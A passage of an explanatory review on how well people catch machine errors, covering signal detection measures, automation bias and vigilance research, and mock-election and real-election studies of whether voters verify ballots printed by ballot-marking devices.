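# Human checking of machine output: when people catch errors and when they miss them

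## How a person catches a machine's error, and how this is measured

Human checking of machine output means relying on a person to catch a machine's mistakes before they do harm. For example, voters read ballots that touchscreen computers have printed for them, radiologists read scans that software has already scored, and programmers read code that a language model wrote. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). Psychologists began studying the subject in the 1940s with radar operators, and have since studied factory inspectors, pilots and doctors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which draws on several disciplines, reports that research so far has found mixed results on whether the checking works.

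A shopper who looks over a supermarket receipt is checking a machine's output. Suppose the shelf label prices a bag of coffee at $6, but the till charges $8 because someone forgot to update it. Getting the $2 back requires five steps. The shopper must look at the receipt, notice that $8 is not the price they remember, decide that the till is wrong and not their reading of the label, and tell someone at the store, who must then refund the money.

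### From the error to its correction

Each of these steps loses people, and the losses multiply. Take some invented numbers. The till overcharges 1,000 shoppers, of whom 40% look at the receipt. Half of those who look notice the wrong price, three quarters of those who notice blame the till, 40% of those who blame the till go back and complain, and the staff refund 80% of the complaints:

1,000 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 48

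So 48 shoppers in 1,000 get their money back, even though no single step has a very low success rate. The shopper is the *checker*, the person who has to detect the machine's errors. The *examination rate*, the share of people who look at the output at all before accepting it, is 40%. The *detection rate*, the share of errors that people notice, is 50% among those who looked and 20% among everyone, so a detection rate given without its denominator is ambiguous. The *reporting rate*, the share of people shown an error who tell someone able to act on it, is 6%.

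Larger type on the receipt might make every shopper who looks notice the error. Refunds would then double to 96, but 904 people would still not get one. This assumes that the later rates stay the same when an earlier one improves, which they may not. For example, shoppers who look only because a sign told them to may look less carefully than those who always check.

How much a low final figure matters depends on the kind of error. If one wrong entry in the price file caused all 1,000 overcharges, a single complaint can end them, provided it reaches somebody who corrects the file. If the till misreads barcodes at random, someone has to catch each error separately. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar distinction between "real-time" oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, and "systemic" oversight, such as a developer retraining the model. They also divide the checker's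 task into steps much like those in the receipt example. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the authority, skill and willingness to step in, and a remedy that is feasible at that moment. A cashier who hears about the coffee but cannot change prices fails at this last stage. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

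### What the checker compares the output with

A person catches an error by noticing that the output differs from something else. Voters can compare a ballot with their memory of whom they meant to vote for, at least in the contests they cared about. A written source is more reliable than memory. A clerk can check an invoice against the order, and a voter can bring a *slate*, a written list of intended votes, and compare it with the printed ballot line by line.

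A radiologist looks at the same scan as the software and forms their own judgement, but when the two disagree, the disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* points out that much of the motivation for AI systems is the hope that they will make better decisions than human experts, who are then expected to catch the systems' bad decisions. A manager who reads a machine's summary of a long document without opening the document is in the worst position, because they have nothing to compare the summary with. They may catch a contradiction or an absurdity, but they can't tell a plausible falsehood from a truth.

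The *verification cost* of an output, the time and effort needed to establish whether it is right, depends largely on what the checker has to hand. Comparing a ballot with a slate takes a minute or so, while confirming a diagnosis may take a second reading of the scan or a biopsy. When checking takes a lot of time or effort, it is tempting to accept the output without it. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed studies from health care and human factors research and found over-reliance on machines in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was complicated to verify.

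*Salience* is how strongly an error, or a prompt to check, draws attention. It is separate from the effort needed to check the error. A missing name on a long ballot is easy to verify but also easy to overlook, whereas a doctor may notice a bizarre diagnosis immediately and then need days to refute it. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind, describes laboratory experiments in which people detected more signals when these were stronger or lasted longer, although the benefit of extra duration levelled off at about four seconds. In one experiment with sound pulses, an abrupt increase in volume halfway through raised detections for the rest of the session. A wrong digit in a table is very different from a flash or a tone, because it looks like the digits around it and its salience depends mostly on what the reader expected to find there.

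### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a checker flags 80 out of 100 wrong outputs but also flags 80 out of every 100 correct ones. Their flags do not distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint sounds and lights, treats the two rates separately. Flagging a wrong output is a *hit*, passing it is a *miss*, and flagging a correct output is a *false alarm*. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the checker flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct outputs flagged.

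The theory supposes that every output leaves the checker with some impression of wrongness, weak or strong. Wrong outputs leave a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, because some errors look fine and some correct outputs look odd. The checker flags whatever passes a certain threshold. From H and F alone one can then work out how far apart the two ranges lie and where the threshold sits. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

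d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. *Sensitivity*, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions made by wrong and correct outputs. A checker with a d′ of zero cannot tell the two apart. The *criterion*, c, is how much evidence the checker needs before flagging an output. It is zero when the checker has no bias either way, positive when they are reluctant to flag and negative when they flag readily.

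Ruth, an imaginary checker, has H = 0.80 and F = 0.10. Her d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and her c is −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22, so she discriminates well and is slightly reluctant to flag. Her colleague Omar has H = 0.90 and F = 0.20. Give each of them 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong:

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 40 | 45 |
| False alarms, out of 950 correct outputs | 95 | 190 |
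| d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| c | 0.22 | −0.22 |

Omar catches five more errors than Ruth and raises 95 more false alarms. He flags output more readily than she does, but he is no better at telling correct output from incorrect. Whether the extra flags are worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does and how much a false alarm does, so the answer will differ between tumours and typing errors.

Quality inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because the inspectors' criterion has changed, and that the remedies for this would fail if their sensitivity had dropped instead. Radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-rays differently. This was partly because they used different thresholds. Radiologists were later told to go through all the images with a low threshold first,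 then re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold.

The formulas assume that both ranges of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. Researchers cannot test either assumption with yes-or-no answers alone, and equal width is often doubtful. When either assumption fails, d′ shifts with the criterion, so small differences in d′ between two groups of checkers deserve some suspicion.

An approval rate, by contrast, does not measure detection, though it is easy to collect because software can log every click on "approve". If a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and approves 980, the approval rate is 98%. It is the same whether the 20 rejected outputs are the wrong ones or are all correct, in which case the reviewer missed every error. The share of correct decisions, another popular measure, can also mislead, because a reviewer who approves all 1,000 outputs unread would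 still score 98%.

Calculating H requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Analysts can find this out later, or they can plant *seeded errors*, known mistakes mixed in among the real outputs, and count how many the checker flags. If a checker finds all ten seeded errors, H = 1 and z is infinite, so analysts commonly enter 0.95 instead. A test with many errors will probably overstate the checker's usual hit rate, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the *prevalence effect*).

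*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using these measures for people who oversee AI. That includes people who look for unfair outputs, though someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anything can count as a hit. Benk and Miller (2026) used the measures in an experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. The 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked unaided, others saw a GPT-4 recommendation that was right 70% of the time, and one group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34 than in the unaided group. The group with tools and no recommendation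 had roughly the same criterion as the unaided group but took 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but did not differ in their criterion.

These were word puzzles, 20 per person, and the "signal" was a theme rather than a machine's mistake, so the size of the shift may not carry over to a clinic. Still, measuring accuracy alone would have missed the shift. The meaning of c's sign also depends on what is chosen as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the decision to accept advice, where a negative c means the person leans towards accepting the machine's answer. In that model, a neutral criterion works best when person and machine are about equally accurate, and leaning towards acceptance works better when the machine is more accurate.

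### Independence

A human checker helps most when they make mistakes on different cases from the machine. *Independence* is the degree to which the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. Suppose a machine makes 200 errors. A checker who judges every case on their own and misses 10% of errors lets 20 through. If the checker instead sees the machine's answer first and adopts it in half of the wrong cases, 100 errors get through. The checker judges the other 100 as carefully as before and misses 10, which brings the total to 110. The detection rate falls from 90% to 45%, even though the checker's skill hasn't changed.

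In general, if the checker adopts a share *a* of the machine's errors and misses a share *m* of the rest, the share that gets through is a + (1 − a)m. With *a* at one half, training the checker to miss none of the rest (m = 0) stops only 10 of the 110 errors that get through. Cutting *a* to a quarter and leaving *m* unchanged stops 45. The loss is also easy to overlook because overall accuracy is high either way. If the checker spoils none of the correct outputs, 98.9% of the final results are right, compared with 99.8% with the independent checker.

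A checker can lose independence from the machine without seeing its answer, because some cases, such as a blurred scan, are hard for both software and doctors. A checker who misses 10% of errors in general might miss 40% of those the machine gets wrong, and then 80 of the 200 get through. Hiding the machine's answer until the checker has committed to their own stops them from adopting it, but doesn't help with cases that are hard for both. *Beyond AI advice* argues for keeping the judgements separate. It compares advice-taking with a method in which the person and machine judge separately and a rule combines their answers, and reports that the second method is more accurate.

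### Automation bias and long watches

Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for following a machine's wrong advice (an error of *commission*) or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of *omission*). *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

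In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors in one experiment. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a symbol on target while they responded to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and gave instructions for responding. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, even though they knew that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not.

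The students followed the aid's errors even though they underrated its reliability, which they afterwards put at about 81% or 82% when it was 94%. Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events against 83.68 for the rest, because it helped more on the ordinary events than it hurt on the twelve bad ones. That trade is fair when all errors are equally serious, but less clearly so when the person is there to catch the machine's failures. Researchers disagree about how far a heavy workload makes the bias worse; *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found no effect of interruptions or task complexity.

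Checkers also miss errors because they have been watching for too long, even with no machine advice to mislead them. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) that Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock-like pointer and report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps instead of one. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detections fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. A half-hour break restored detection completely, according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*.

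After 75 years, researchers still disagree about what declines during a watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the disagreement to the early 1960s, when one pair of researchers found that watchers' criterion had become stricter and another pair found that their sensitivity had fallen. People may also just stop looking. Someone who is daydreaming produces no hits and no false alarms, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. For a checker, the failure would then come at the first step, in the examination rate, where being better at recognising errors doesn't help. The results of Mackworth's attempts at a remedy fit this explanation fairly well. A telephone call in the middle of the watch raised detections sharply, while telling people in advance that a dangerous stretch was coming had no effect.

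## Mock elections: do voters notice a misprinted ballot?

A *ballot-marking device* (BMD) is a touchscreen computer that prints a voter's choices on a paper ballot. The voter goes through the contests on the screen, looks over a summary page called the review screen, and presses a button to print. They then carry the sheet to a scanner, which counts the votes and drops the paper into a box. BMDs help people who can't hold a pen or read small print, can offer several languages, and stop voters from choosing too many candidates in a contest. Some places in the United States offer them only to voters who ask, while others have everyone vote on them.

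Suppose a voter picks Alvarez for sheriff and the machine prints Baker. The scanner counts a vote for Baker, and so would officials recounting by hand, because the machine stores no votes and the paper is the official record. Ballots are secret, so only the voter knows that the name should be Alvarez. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) notes that this leaves it to voters to check the paper, and that most of them don't check carefully, if at all. Even a voter who notices the mistake can't prove that the machine made it, because a poll worker can't tell whether the machine printed the wrong name or the voter pressed it by accident.

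Researchers measure how often voters notice errors by holding mock elections and deliberately altering the voters' choices. The earliest of these experiments used machines with no paper ballot and altered the review screen. *The Usability of Electronic Voting Machines* (Everett, 2007) found that over 60% of voters did not notice. *A Review of the Literature on Voter Verification and Ballot Review* (Quesenbery, Chapman and colleagues, 2024), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects the later results. In 2009, Campbell and Byrne raised the detection rate to 50% of all participants by giving stronger instructions to review and highlighting any contest without a vote. People noticed more often when a vote had disappeared (69%) than when one name had replaced another (39%). In 2013, Acemyan and colleagues tried to make students care about the outcome by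 building a ballot around real people and events on their campus, but only 25% noticed the changes. The same year, Gilbert and colleagues tested a machine that showed the review four contests at a time and then printed a ballot, and 74% of participants caught a change on the screen and another 16% caught one on the paper.

Some older voting machines had a printer that showed each voter a strip of paper behind glass. Herrnson, Niemi and colleagues found that voters largely ignored the paper (*The Importance of Usability Testing of Voting Systems*). In a laboratory study by Selker and colleagues, 17% of voters noticed that the strip differed from their choices (cited in Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*). Other researchers have criticised the laboratory study's methods.

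### One error on every ballot

In July and September 2019, Bernhard and colleagues set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They invited visitors to join a study of the usability of a new type of voting machine, and did not mention security or errors. The 241 participants voted in the first 13 contests from the city's 2018 midterm ballot, on real voting machines that the researchers had modified. The review screen showed each voter's choices correctly, but the printed ballot always contained an error in one contest. For most groups, the program picked a contest at random and removed the voter's choice, replaced it with another, or filled in a choice that the voter had left blank.

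An observer noted whether each person examined the printed ballot for at least two seconds. Researchers playing the poll workers recorded anyone who told them about a problem. Participants also reported in an exit survey whether they had noticed anything odd about the ballot. One of the nine groups had a full ballot, which lists every candidate with an oval beside each name. The rest had a summary ballot, which lists only the voter's selections.

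| Condition | People | Examined the ballot | Reported the error in the survey | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help, full ballot | 31 | 41.9% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| No help, summary ballot | 31 | 32.3% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| No help, choices only removed | 29 | 44.8% | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Instruction before voting | 30 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
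| Statement at the scanner | 25 | 92.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Question at the scanner | 31 | 38.7% | 19.4% | 12.9% |
| Slate, plus the statement | 13 | 100.0% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Slate, plus the question | 21 | 95.2% | 71.4% | 85.7% |

Across the three groups without help, 40% of participants examined their ballots. On average, 7.8% identified the error in the survey, and 6.6% (6 of 91) reported it. The other 85 put a wrong ballot into the scanner. Neither the style of ballot nor the kind of alteration made a significant difference.

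Of the 44 participants in the whole experiment who mentioned a discrepancy in the survey, five thought they might have made the mistake themselves. One of them found a vote for a member of Congress and could not remember casting it, but said they might have. Three participants worried that they wouldn't know what to do about a wrong printout in a real election.

Every ballot contained an error, so nobody could raise a false alarm. The experiment therefore can't show whether a prompt made voters better at telling a misprinted ballot from a correct one (a higher d′) or only more willing to report a problem (a lower criterion).

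People who noticed the error took an average of 121 seconds between printing the ballot and submitting it, compared with 43 seconds for people who did not. The researchers lost the timings for the sign group and the group that heard only the question because of a clock fault. Slower checking probably catches more errors, but some of the extra time must be a result of noticing, since a person who finds the wrong name on their ballot reads it again and may go looking for a poll worker.

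Detection also depended on which contest was altered. The ballot began with five prominent contests, from governor to representative in Congress. Among people who received no help, 5 of the 37 who had one of these altered (14%) reported it in the survey, compared with 2 of the 54 whose alteration came further down the ballot. These numbers are very small, but errors nearer the top were also more likely to be noticed across the whole experiment. Voters presumably remember their choice for governor better than their choice for a minor office. Party labels also helped some people. One participant who had voted Republican for governor spotted a Libertarian on the printed ballot. A candidate from another party stands out to someone who voted for only one party, so how noticeable a misprint is can depend on how the person voted.

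### Signs, spoken prompts and slates

The sign above the scanner, which instructed voters to check their printed ballots, made no measurable difference. Eleven of the 30 people in that group did not notice it. Having a poll worker tell people at check-in to check their ballots carefully before scanning them also had no significant effect.

Bernhard and colleagues compare failing to check a printed ballot to a *post-completion error*, in which a person reaches their main goal and forgets the step that comes after it, such as taking their card from a cash machine once they have the money. Voters who have pressed "Print Ballot" feel that they have voted, and they are no longer thinking about whatever they heard at check-in. A poll worker who speaks to them between the printer and the scanner interrupts them when they need to check the ballot. Research on computer security also supports interrupting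 voters, because people heed a warning that interrupts their work more often than one they can ignore.

Two groups without slates heard a prompt at the scanner, and on average 14% of them, or eight people out of 56, told a poll worker about the error. That is about double the rate without help, but the increase was not statistically significant. The wording of the prompt may have mattered. In one group, the poll worker said that the paper ballot was the official record of the vote. Of the 25 people in this group, 23 looked at the paper, but only four found the error. In the other group, the poll worker asked voters whether they had carefully reviewed each selection on the printed ballot. Only 12 of 31 looked, yet six people reported the error in the survey. Perhaps the statement gave people a reason to glance at the sheet, while the question reminded them what checking it would involve. Some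 thought the question was about the screen, including one voter who replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right."

The reporting rate was by far the highest in the group that got both the question and a slate of candidates to vote for, which they could carry with them. In that group, 18 of 21 people told a poll worker about the error. It was the only group whose reporting rate was significantly higher than the rate without help. With only 21 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 97%, so the true rate could be well below the 85.7% that is usually quoted. Of the 13 people who got a slate and the statement, five reported the error, with an interval of about 14% to 68%.

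The researchers had generated the slate at random, with an even mix of parties, and some participants refused to vote for it. Of the 26 who followed it exactly, 73% reported the error, compared with one of the eight who departed from it. This would make sense if people found the error by comparing the printed ballot with the slate, since the slate is little help once it no longer matches their votes. But people who follow instructions exactly may also read more carefully.

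### "They can, but they don't"

Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, argued that figures such as 6.6% combine two different failures. Some voters never look at the paper, and others look but miss the error. If most failures are of the first kind, election offices can address them with instructions, voter education or a different polling place layout. The second kind is harder to fix because it depends on people's memory and attention.

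To separate the two, they recruited 108 people in the Houston area and gave each a slate of famous names, such as Mark Twain and Thomas Edison. The ballot had either 5 or 40 contests. When the participant pressed the print button, an experimenter secretly printed a prepared ballot with errors in either one contest or about 40% of them. Some participants got reminders to check, both on the screen and from the experimenter, before voting and again after printing, while the others got none.

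Of the 108 people, 25 (23.1%) examined the printed ballot, and 19 of them found at least one error. That is 76% of those who looked and 17.6% of everyone. The paper concludes that most voters can find the errors but most don't try. Reminders raised the examination rate from 2% to 44%. People were also more likely to examine the short ballot (33%) than the long one (14%).

The first half of that conclusion is based on 25 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 55% to 91%. If the groups with and without reminders were the same size, about 24 of the 25 had been reminded to check. All 25 had a slate with them throughout. Some had a ballot with errors in 16 of its 40 contests, and finding any one of these counted as success. The sample was also too small to show whether the number of errors, their position or the design of the ballot affected detection. For example,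 more people found errors in the middle of the ballot than at the top, contrary to what the researchers expected, but the difference was not significant.

Two years later the same laboratory ran a more direct test. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) told 64 people before they voted that they would need to find any place where the paper differed from their choices. After the vote, the researchers asked participants to circle or highlight any errors and said there might be none. Participants again had a slate and kept it. Across the 1,440 contests they checked, they missed three errors and raised one false alarm.

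If the researchers filled their conditions evenly, 224 of those contests were wrong. The hit rate was then 98.7% and the false-alarm rate below 0.1%, which gives a d′ of about 5.4, compared with 2.12 for the imaginary checkers Ruth and Omar. Ballot length and design made no difference to accuracy, because almost nobody made a mistake. People spent an average of 57 seconds checking 5 contests and 226 seconds checking 40, or about 11 and 6 seconds per contest. At the faster speed, checking the 13 contests in Ann Arbor would have taken about 73 seconds. Half of the people there who missed the error had submitted their ballots within 32 seconds of printing them, including the walk to the scanner.

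People can find errors on a ballot when they have a list to check it against, know they are looking for errors and take long enough. Kortum and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that the list almost certainly helped, because it turned the task into a visual comparison and people didn't have to remember anything. Most voters don't bring a list, and the evidence on whether they can find errors without one is much less encouraging.

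In the seven Ann Arbor groups without a slate, the observer saw 89 people examine their ballots, and 22 people reported the error in the survey, so about a quarter of those who looked found it. In the two groups with a slate, 33 people looked and 20 (61%) reported it, not far from the 76% in Houston. The review-screen experiments had also found that people told how to vote noticed changes more often. Quesenbery and colleagues report that in Everett's original experiment, 52% of people told how to vote noticed the changes, compared with 12% of people who made their own choices. In Campbell and Byrne's experiment, the figures were 64% and 44%.

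Two seconds is a low bar for having looked, and many of the 89 may have glanced at the sheet without really trying to read it. That would fit "they can, but they don't", and it may explain much of the gap between Ann Arbor and Houston. But it also weakens the practical conclusion, because many prompts will produce only a glance. The statement that the paper was the official record raised the share of voters who examined it from 40% to 92%, but the share of those who examined it and reported the error in the survey stayed at somewhat under a fifth.

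Memory seems to be part of the problem. In a test at a Tennessee primary election, also described by Quesenbery and colleagues, DeMillo and Marks showed voters a blank ballot and asked whether it was the same as the one they had just used. On some of the ballots, the researchers had swapped in a contest or candidates from another district. Of 39 people with an altered ballot, 17 said it was wrong, as did 8 of 59 people with a correct one. These voters told wrong ballots from right ones rather poorly (d′ of about 0.9) and were reluctant to call a ballot wrong (c of about 0.6). More than half of those with an altered ballot missed the alteration, even though they knew what they were looking for. Voters may remember their own choices better than they remember which contests were on the ballot, so these figures don't apply directly to misprinted votes.

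However, having a slate does not make people check their ballots. All the Houston participants had one, and without reminders 2% examined the ballot. In Ann Arbor, everyone with a slate also heard a prompt at the scanner, so the high reporting rate there came from the two together. Knowing that there may be errors probably also helps, since it gives people a reason to read every line. But none of these experiments told people to search a printed ballot for misprinted votes without also giving them a slate, so they don't show how much of the near-perfect score in 2022 came from the slate and how much from the instruction.

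### What voters think the printout is

Why do so few voters look for errors, if they can find them with a little help? For *How Voters Review and Verify Ballots*, Chapman, Baumeister and Quesenbery (2024) watched 35 people in Boston, Los Angeles and Baltimore vote twice, once on a hand-marked ballot and once on one of three BMDs, and interviewed them. The researchers did not alter the ballots. They wanted to see what people did with the printout and what they thought it was.

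Fewer than half of the voters correctly said that their vote was cast when the printed ballot went into the ballot box. Others believed that the touchscreen, or "the cloud", had already recorded it and that the paper was a receipt or a backup. One Los Angeles voter thought the printout was "just my copy to keep". A few people said they didn't expect the printout to differ from the screen, because that doesn't happen with their printer at home. They had checked the review screen carefully and saw no point in checking the same choices again.

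The machines' own messages encouraged this view. Before printing, one machine displayed the words "This is your last chance to go back and make any changes". Another warned voters that they could make no changes after printing, then asked them to double-check the paper and see a poll worker about any mistake. Voters who believe the warning have little reason to follow the request, although they can in fact get help to correct a mistake before casting the ballot. The first machine also displayed helpful instructions, but by then voters were waiting for the ballot to come out of the printer. They then had to work out what to do with the sheet, which took up attention they might have given to reading it.

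About a third of participants checked the BMD printout carefully, a third glanced at it and a third didn't check it. On the BMDs, participants made 16 mistakes of their own that the researchers could confirm, such as skipping a contest or choosing someone they hadn't intended. They corrected five while marking the ballot, six from the review screen and none after printing, and cast their ballots with the other five uncorrected. Some knew about a mistake and left it, perhaps because the election was not real, but others learned of theirs only in the interview.

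These interviews help explain the result for the statement group in Ann Arbor. Almost everyone in that group looked at the paper after a poll worker told them it was the official record, perhaps because many had until then taken it for a receipt. The interviews also suggest that officials could remove an obstacle to checking simply by rewording the screens that tell voters they have finished.

Beyond that, researchers have more proposals than results. The Center for Civic Design's *Ensuring that voters verify their ballot needs a holistic approach* recommends reminding voters throughout their visit to the polling place. Kortum and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention as warnings became more frequent, so more reminders may not mean more checking. Their 2022 paper suggests a separate table between the machine and the scanner, where voters would expect to check the ballot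 as one of three stages of voting and could do so without holding up the queue for the machine. *Check it to Protect it* (2025), from Rice University, describes mock elections with 60 Rice undergraduates, designed to identify what leads voters to verify a BMD ballot, the step at which most of the Houston participants had failed. It is hard to generalise from students to other voters. The lowest detection rate among the review-screen experiments, 25%, came from Rice undergraduates who took part for course credit.

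### Making the ballot easier to read

A voter who checks a printed ballot may find cramped capital letters and a barcode between the heading and the first contest. Baumeister, Quesenbery and Laskowski (2025), in *Legibility of Summary-Style Printed Ballots*, examined seven summary ballots from current voting systems for NIST. All could be read, but some took much more effort than others. The researchers concluded that spacing and arrangement mattered at least as much as type size, which they had expected to matter most. The type ranged from 8 to 12 points. On one ballot in 9-point type, the lines were so close together that the tail of a "g" or "y" touched the letters below. The clearest ballots separated the contests with white space or thin lines, put the candidates' names in bold, and placed election codes where they didn't interrupt reading. Notices for blank contests also varied, and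 one ballot used "UNDER_VOTE_BY", which few voters are likely to understand.

This was an expert analysis and did not measure whether voters found more errors on the better ballots. Experiments that compared designs found little evidence of a large effect on sighted voters. In Houston, 23% of people examined the ballot whether its layout was traditional or based on user-centred design. The 2022 participants made almost no mistakes with either. In Ann Arbor, people reported errors at the same rate on full and summary ballots, although with 31 people in each group the study could have detected only a big difference. Better layout may still help people who are tired, hurried or poor readers, but it does not address the belief that the paper is a receipt.

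A blind voter's ability to check a ballot can depend on its layout. Many blind voters use phone apps that photograph a page and read it aloud. Baumeister and colleagues tried four such apps on the seven ballots, and only one ballot, which had a single column of plain text, came out accurately on all four. On other ballots, the apps sometimes ran neighbouring contests together, so listeners couldn't tell which candidate belonged to which office. Shadows and poor lighting made the results worse, and a blind voter can't judge the light. People in the Ann Arbor and Houston experiments read their ballots by eye, and the Houston researchers required normal or corrected vision, so the detection rates from those experiments don't describe voters who depend on an app.

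### From a mock election to a real one

Mock elections may make voters look more careless or more careful than they are. In 2020 Kortum and colleagues argued that their examination rate was probably a lower bound, because people have more reason to check a vote that counts. The Ann Arbor study provides weak evidence for this. Participants who said they had voted in the 2018 midterm, whose ballot the researchers reused, detected the error 20% of the time, compared with 3% for those who had not. But the second group had only 32 people, and the researchers did not establish the difference statistically.

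Other features of the experiments probably raised detection rates. More than half of the Ann Arbor participants had a master's, professional or doctoral degree. The participants had volunteered to try out a new machine and knew that researchers were present. Reporting an error may also be easier in a library than at a busy polling place, where voters can be reluctant to draw attention to themselves or hold up the queue. Every ballot in these experiments contained an error, while misprints in real elections are so rare that a voter could check for a lifetime and never see one. The prevalence effect should then reduce detection, even among people who began by checking carefully.

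The examination rate depends so heavily on the setting that no single figure can be applied elsewhere. Without prompting, it was 2% among Houston participants voting for celebrities and 40% among Ann Arbor library visitors voting on a real ballot. In a mock election that Los Angeles County held in September 2019 to test its new voting system, observers saw 51% of voters check the printout, according to Quesenbery and colleagues. Comparisons within each experiment are more informative because the groups being compared were in the same artificial situation. In Houston, reminders raised the examination rate from almost nothing to nearly half. They would probably have some effect at a real polling place too, though the size of the effect could be very different.

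The effect of slates is harder to judge because the researchers chose the candidates, and participants may have checked the paper carefully only because they were assigned unfamiliar names. If voters wrote their own lists, they would choose people they want to elect, which might make them check more carefully or might make them feel they already know the answers. Bernhard and colleagues tentatively recommend that election offices encourage such lists, but note that they would help only the voters who can be persuaded to bring one. Researchers can't misprint ballots in a real election to test this. They can watch who looks at the paper and count the complaints, but they don't know how many errors there were to find.

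## Printed ballots in real elections, 2018 to 2026

In May 2018, Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks watched 87 voters handle their printed ballots at a polling place in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, during a primary election. The observers were too far away to read the ballots. The computer scientist Andrew Appel summarises the results in *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He reports that 47% of the voters fed the ballot into the scanner without looking at it, and the others looked at it for an average of 3.9 seconds.

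The ballot had 18 contests, so voters who looked at it spent an average of about a fifth of a second on each. In the 2022 experiment by Kortum and colleagues, where people missed almost no errors, participants with a long ballot took about six seconds per contest. Checking the Gatlinburg ballot at that speed would take 108 seconds. The roughly 46 voters who looked at their ballots spent a total of about 180 seconds on them, so at most one can have read the whole ballot that carefully. A voter who cares about only two or three contests would need much less time. The design of the printout may also have discouraged people from checking, since Juan Gilbert, who works on another ballot-marking system, commented under the post that the printout was very hard to read.

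In a much larger study commissioned by Georgia's secretary of state, observers timed over 4,000 voters in 39 precincts on election day in November 2020. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, which obtained the study through a public records request, reported that 20% of voters did not check their ballots at all. Another 31% looked for less than one second, 30% for one to five seconds and 19% for more than five seconds.

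The examination rate in Georgia was therefore 80%, 49% or 19%, depending on how long a look has to last before it counts. With the two-second minimum from the Ann Arbor experiment, it would fall between 19% and 49%. So the 40% of Ann Arbor participants who examined their ballots without help were probably fairly typical, while the 2% in Houston was far too low to describe real voters. Asking people whether they checked is less reliable than watching them. *No Simple Answers* (Adler, 2022), a guide to BMD security from the Center for Democracy & Technology, cites a poll in which 90% of Georgia voters said they had reviewed their paper ballots.

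Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said the study showed "once and for all" that the voting system was accurate. He said that millions of voters had checked their ballots, and that this proved the counted votes were the ones they intended. DeMillo drew the opposite conclusion. He asked, "If it is hacked, would you ever know?" and argued that someone who tampered with the machines would know that many voters cast their ballots without checking them.

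Raffensperger's conclusion doesn't follow for any single ballot, because half the voters barely glanced at theirs and a voter can look at an error without noticing it. It is more plausible for the election as a whole, because if the machines had misprinted many ballots, some of the voters who did look should have complained, and the newspaper found no reports of misprints. The hand count of all 5 million Georgia ballots after the election couldn't show whether the ballots matched voters' choices, because the counters had only the printed ballots.

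### Northampton County's two misprints

Voters in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, received misprinted ballots. The county uses the ExpressVote XL, made by Election Systems & Software (ES&S), which combines a ballot-marking device and a scanner in one cabinet. The voter inserts a nearly blank card and makes their choices on a large touchscreen. The machine prints the choices on the card, once in words and once as bar codes, and displays the card behind glass. The voter checks the words, and if they approve the card, the machine counts the bar codes and drops the card into a box.

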